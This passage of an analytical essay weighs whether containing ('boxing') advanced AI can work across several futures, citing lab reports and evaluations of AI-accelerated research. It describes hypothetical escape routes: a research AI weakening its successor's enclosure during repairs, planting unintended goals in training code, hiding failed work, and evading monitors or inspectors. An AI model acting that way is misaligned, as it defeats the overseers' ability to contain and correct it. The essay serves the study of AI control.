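|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team makes a sudden jump | Yes | At first | Doubtful | Possible | Doubtful | If quick | Central | Recognition |
| AI speeds up research in one laboratory | Only to outsiders | While its lead lasts | Likely | Only if planned | Doubtful | Alignment research | Central | Closed start |
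| Several laboratories release in stages | No | No | By degrees | In part | For weeks | Testing | A temporary aid | Use |
| Open-weight models stay close behind | No | No | By degrees | No | Possible | Short delay | Nearly irrelevant | Single place |
| Agreement confines work to a few sites | Not needed | By law | Through inspection | By law | Better odds | Study without a race | Central | Single place |

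These futures can overlap or follow one another. Several laboratories might advance together for three years, for example, before one of them pulled away.

### A small team makes a sudden jump

If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, the danger will first appear in one system, when nothing like it exists elsewhere. Keeping that system contained would then matter a great deal, but the team would have to contain it before knowing what it is.

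Suppose eight researchers try 500 variations of a promising method over two years, and the 431st works far better than any before it. They couldn't have known in advance which one it would be, so to contain it they would have had to box all 500. Keeping small experiments offline takes little effort, so light containment for every run is realistic. Heavy containment, with people watching day and night, would take more staff than the team has.

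The researchers could start every run in a lightly secured box and have the run stop automatically if the system's score climbs faster than expected. They could then move the system to a stronger box before continuing. This works only if the score climbs before the system learns to escape, and if the score reflects what makes the system dangerous.

### AI speeds up research inside one laboratory

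In this future, the public sees a slightly better model every few months, while inside one large laboratory an unreleased model does so much of the research that progress there keeps accelerating. Suppose public models gain 10 points a year on some test, while the laboratory's private models gain 40 in six months. If the laboratory produces a new version every week, each is only about 1.5 points better than the last, so its staff see no jump. When it releases the latest version, everyone else sees four years' worth of progress in a day. Steady improvement in public models therefore can't rule out much faster progress inside a laboratory.

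Laboratories already have stronger models than they release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company was experimenting on its Astra models in July, before the public could use them. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by language-model agents for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The agents wrote research code, watched training runs and fixed faults in the laboratory's systems. But people still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

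METR found a similar change at Anthropic, which it studied for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

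Most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says the company does not yet have an AI that can design and develop its successor without people.

### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiments are worth running, a skill AI researchers need. It used eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test described each experiment to a separate AI agent, which wrote the code, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts did the tasks under the same conditions,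 with at least two on each task, and the paper compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

The main measure compares how much processor time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt with Opus cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

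The newest models reach good results much sooner, but their best results have not been improving any faster than before. Final scores, regardless of how long a model took to reach them, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Real research is also messier than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by half or more, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have called for one.

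Jaffe and Sherburn also put their growth rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raised the probability that better research judgment alone would make progress self-reinforcing from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. In a second model, progress could sustain itself under most assumptions if AI directed all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all if more than about 30% of spending went to experiments.

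Both OpenAI and Anthropic are speeding up, so the evidence so far fits several laboratories accelerating together at least as well as it fits one pulling away from the rest. How much a leader gains depends on how much AI also speeds up its rivals. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and AI doubles its pace. After six months, it has made 12 months' worth of progress. If its rival continues at the old pace, the lead grows to nine months, but if AI speeds up the rival's research 1.8 times, the lead grows only to 4.2 months. A laboratory would be more likely to pull away if it kept its best model for its own research, because rivals could neither use that model nor train on its answers.

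### Boxing an AI that does research

If one laboratory does get far ahead of the others, boxing is central, because the most dangerous systems are all in one organisation and the public has only weaker ones. Whether boxing can work depends on the closed start. An AI that does a laboratory's research needs access to its code, computers and staff, and may have had that access for months before it becomes dangerous.

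The code matters most, because a research AI might write part of the program that trains its successor. A small change to that program could give the successor a goal that nobody intended. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Alice built a new technology by following instructions she didn't understand. Here, the new technology is another AI, which may be more capable than the one that wrote the instructions.

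The AI also has to run jobs on many processors and find out why jobs fail. Agents at OpenAI already repair research infrastructure. An AI with that access could weaken the enclosure meant for the next model, perhaps by leaving a connection open during a routine repair.

Staff have to read the AI's results and decide what to do next. With 3.1 days of agent work for each human workday, each person has about 25 hours of agent work to check per day. If checking an hour of work takes six minutes, that takes each person two and a half hours a day. With ten times as many agents, it would take about 25 hours a day, so staff would have to leave most of the work unread or ask another AI to check it.

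Restricting one model may not slow a laboratory's research much either. In August, OpenAI moved Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the processors allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the processors, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Much AI research would therefore continue outside a box around the best model.

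One alternative is to enclose the whole research site, so that the AI could reach the code and processors inside but would have no connection to the outside. OpenAI's offline training is a step in this direction, though its employees still use approved models with internet access. Even in a fully enclosed site, the staff would remain a channel to the outside, because they would read the AI's work and then leave each day.

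*TasteVal* suggests another arrangement, in which the strongest model chooses experiments and an older, better understood one runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn had AI monitors check every experiment description and report. For comparison, they also had one model, Claude Opus 4.8, both plan and run the experiments. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the work divided and 0.80 without, a difference well within the margin of error, though dividing the work nearly doubled the cost. A laboratory might therefore lose little by not letting its best model run experiments itself. But the planner in these tests could use the internet, and a real laboratory would have to judge much larger experiments, some of which might have effects that the monitors didn't foresee.

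If the box held, the laboratory could put the contained AI to work on alignment. OpenAI gives this as one reason for automating research, but admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to an aligned AI that fully automates its own improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear alignment would fall behind other abilities. Limiting the AI's access would also be much easier before it did most of the research, because removing that access later would halt the laboratory's own work.

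### Several laboratories release in stages

This future is closest to the situation in December 2026. Several developers have models of similar ability, test each one in a sandbox and then release it in stages. A box can't keep an ability out of the world for long, so its value depends on whether the test results change what the developer does.

Suppose a developer boxes its model for six weeks and finds in the third week that the model hides failed work. If the developer retrains the model or builds a monitor for that fault, the six weeks were useful. If it releases the model unchanged on the planned date, the box has only delayed the release briefly, and a rival's model may have taken its place in the meantime.

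Developers could learn more from each box if they shared their results. If four developers each spent six weeks on tests, they could pool 24 weeks of results, at least for faults their models had in common. But they also have reasons not to share, since test results that expose a fault may also reveal how a company trained its model. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

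### Open-weight models stay close behind

If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, the ability is no longer in one place, and boxing the best model hardly matters. Even a perfect box gives the world only a few months before the next open model catches up.

If the leading laboratories doubled their pace, the same four-month gap would matter more, because it would contain eight months of progress at the old rate. The leaders might briefly have a dangerous ability that no open model came close to.

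The answer also depends on how much computing power an ability requires. A criminal with one powerful computer might use an open model to break into a company, but couldn't use it to run a laboratory's research programme, which needs thousands of processors. Open weights therefore spread the ability to hack more widely than the ability to build the next AI, so boxing could still have some value for systems that do research.

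### An agreement confines development to a few sites

Governments could create a single place by law if technology doesn't supply one. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. No government has yet enacted a ban.

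A complete ban would leave nothing to box if everyone obeyed it. But if the ban ends only when scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe, they need some way to find out. The agreement could, for example, let a few licensed sites develop more capable systems under inspection and forbid everyone else to do so. This plan would depend on boxing, which would work only as long as the agreement kept development at those sites.

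Such an agreement would require governments to define what only licensed sites may do, find large data centres elsewhere and punish violators, even powerful states. Some supporters of a ban take nuclear non-proliferation treaties as their model. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which has few uses. Processors have many, so AI inspectors would have to check whether the machines they found were training a forbidden model or doing something else, such as forecasting the weather. Opponents argue that nobody can draw a precise line between advanced AGI and superintelligence, and that a ban could drive research underground.

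If the agreement held, it would help with several conditions at once. It could require every new system to start offline and stay offline until inspectors approved its release. An eighteen-month study would no longer come too late, because no rival could lawfully use the time to overtake the site. There would also be fewer boxes to guard. If each box had a 90% chance of holding for a year and they failed independently, the chance that all would hold would be about 73% with three sites and 12% with twenty developers.

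But the rules would need constant revision. Suppose they cover every site with more than 100,000 advanced processors. If a dangerous model needs about that many now and better methods halve the number every year, it will need only 12,500 after three years, and inspectors won't be visiting sites that small. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card might be enough, no limit based on size would work. An agreement also couldn't recall the open-weight models that people already have, so it could create a closed start only for abilities those models lack.

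OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want to limit AI's capability rather than its location. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

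These limits wouldn't create a single place, because any number of laboratories could work just below them. They could still make a box more useful, because a developer that spent six months studying a contained model would lose little ground to a rival that had stopped at the same limit. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That dismisses the principle too readily, but the proposal can't hold any developer back until somebody sets a numerical limit.

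Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. But reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities without making it better at predicting text. Inspectors who relied on perplexity alone might therefore miss a model that had just learned to break out of its sandbox.
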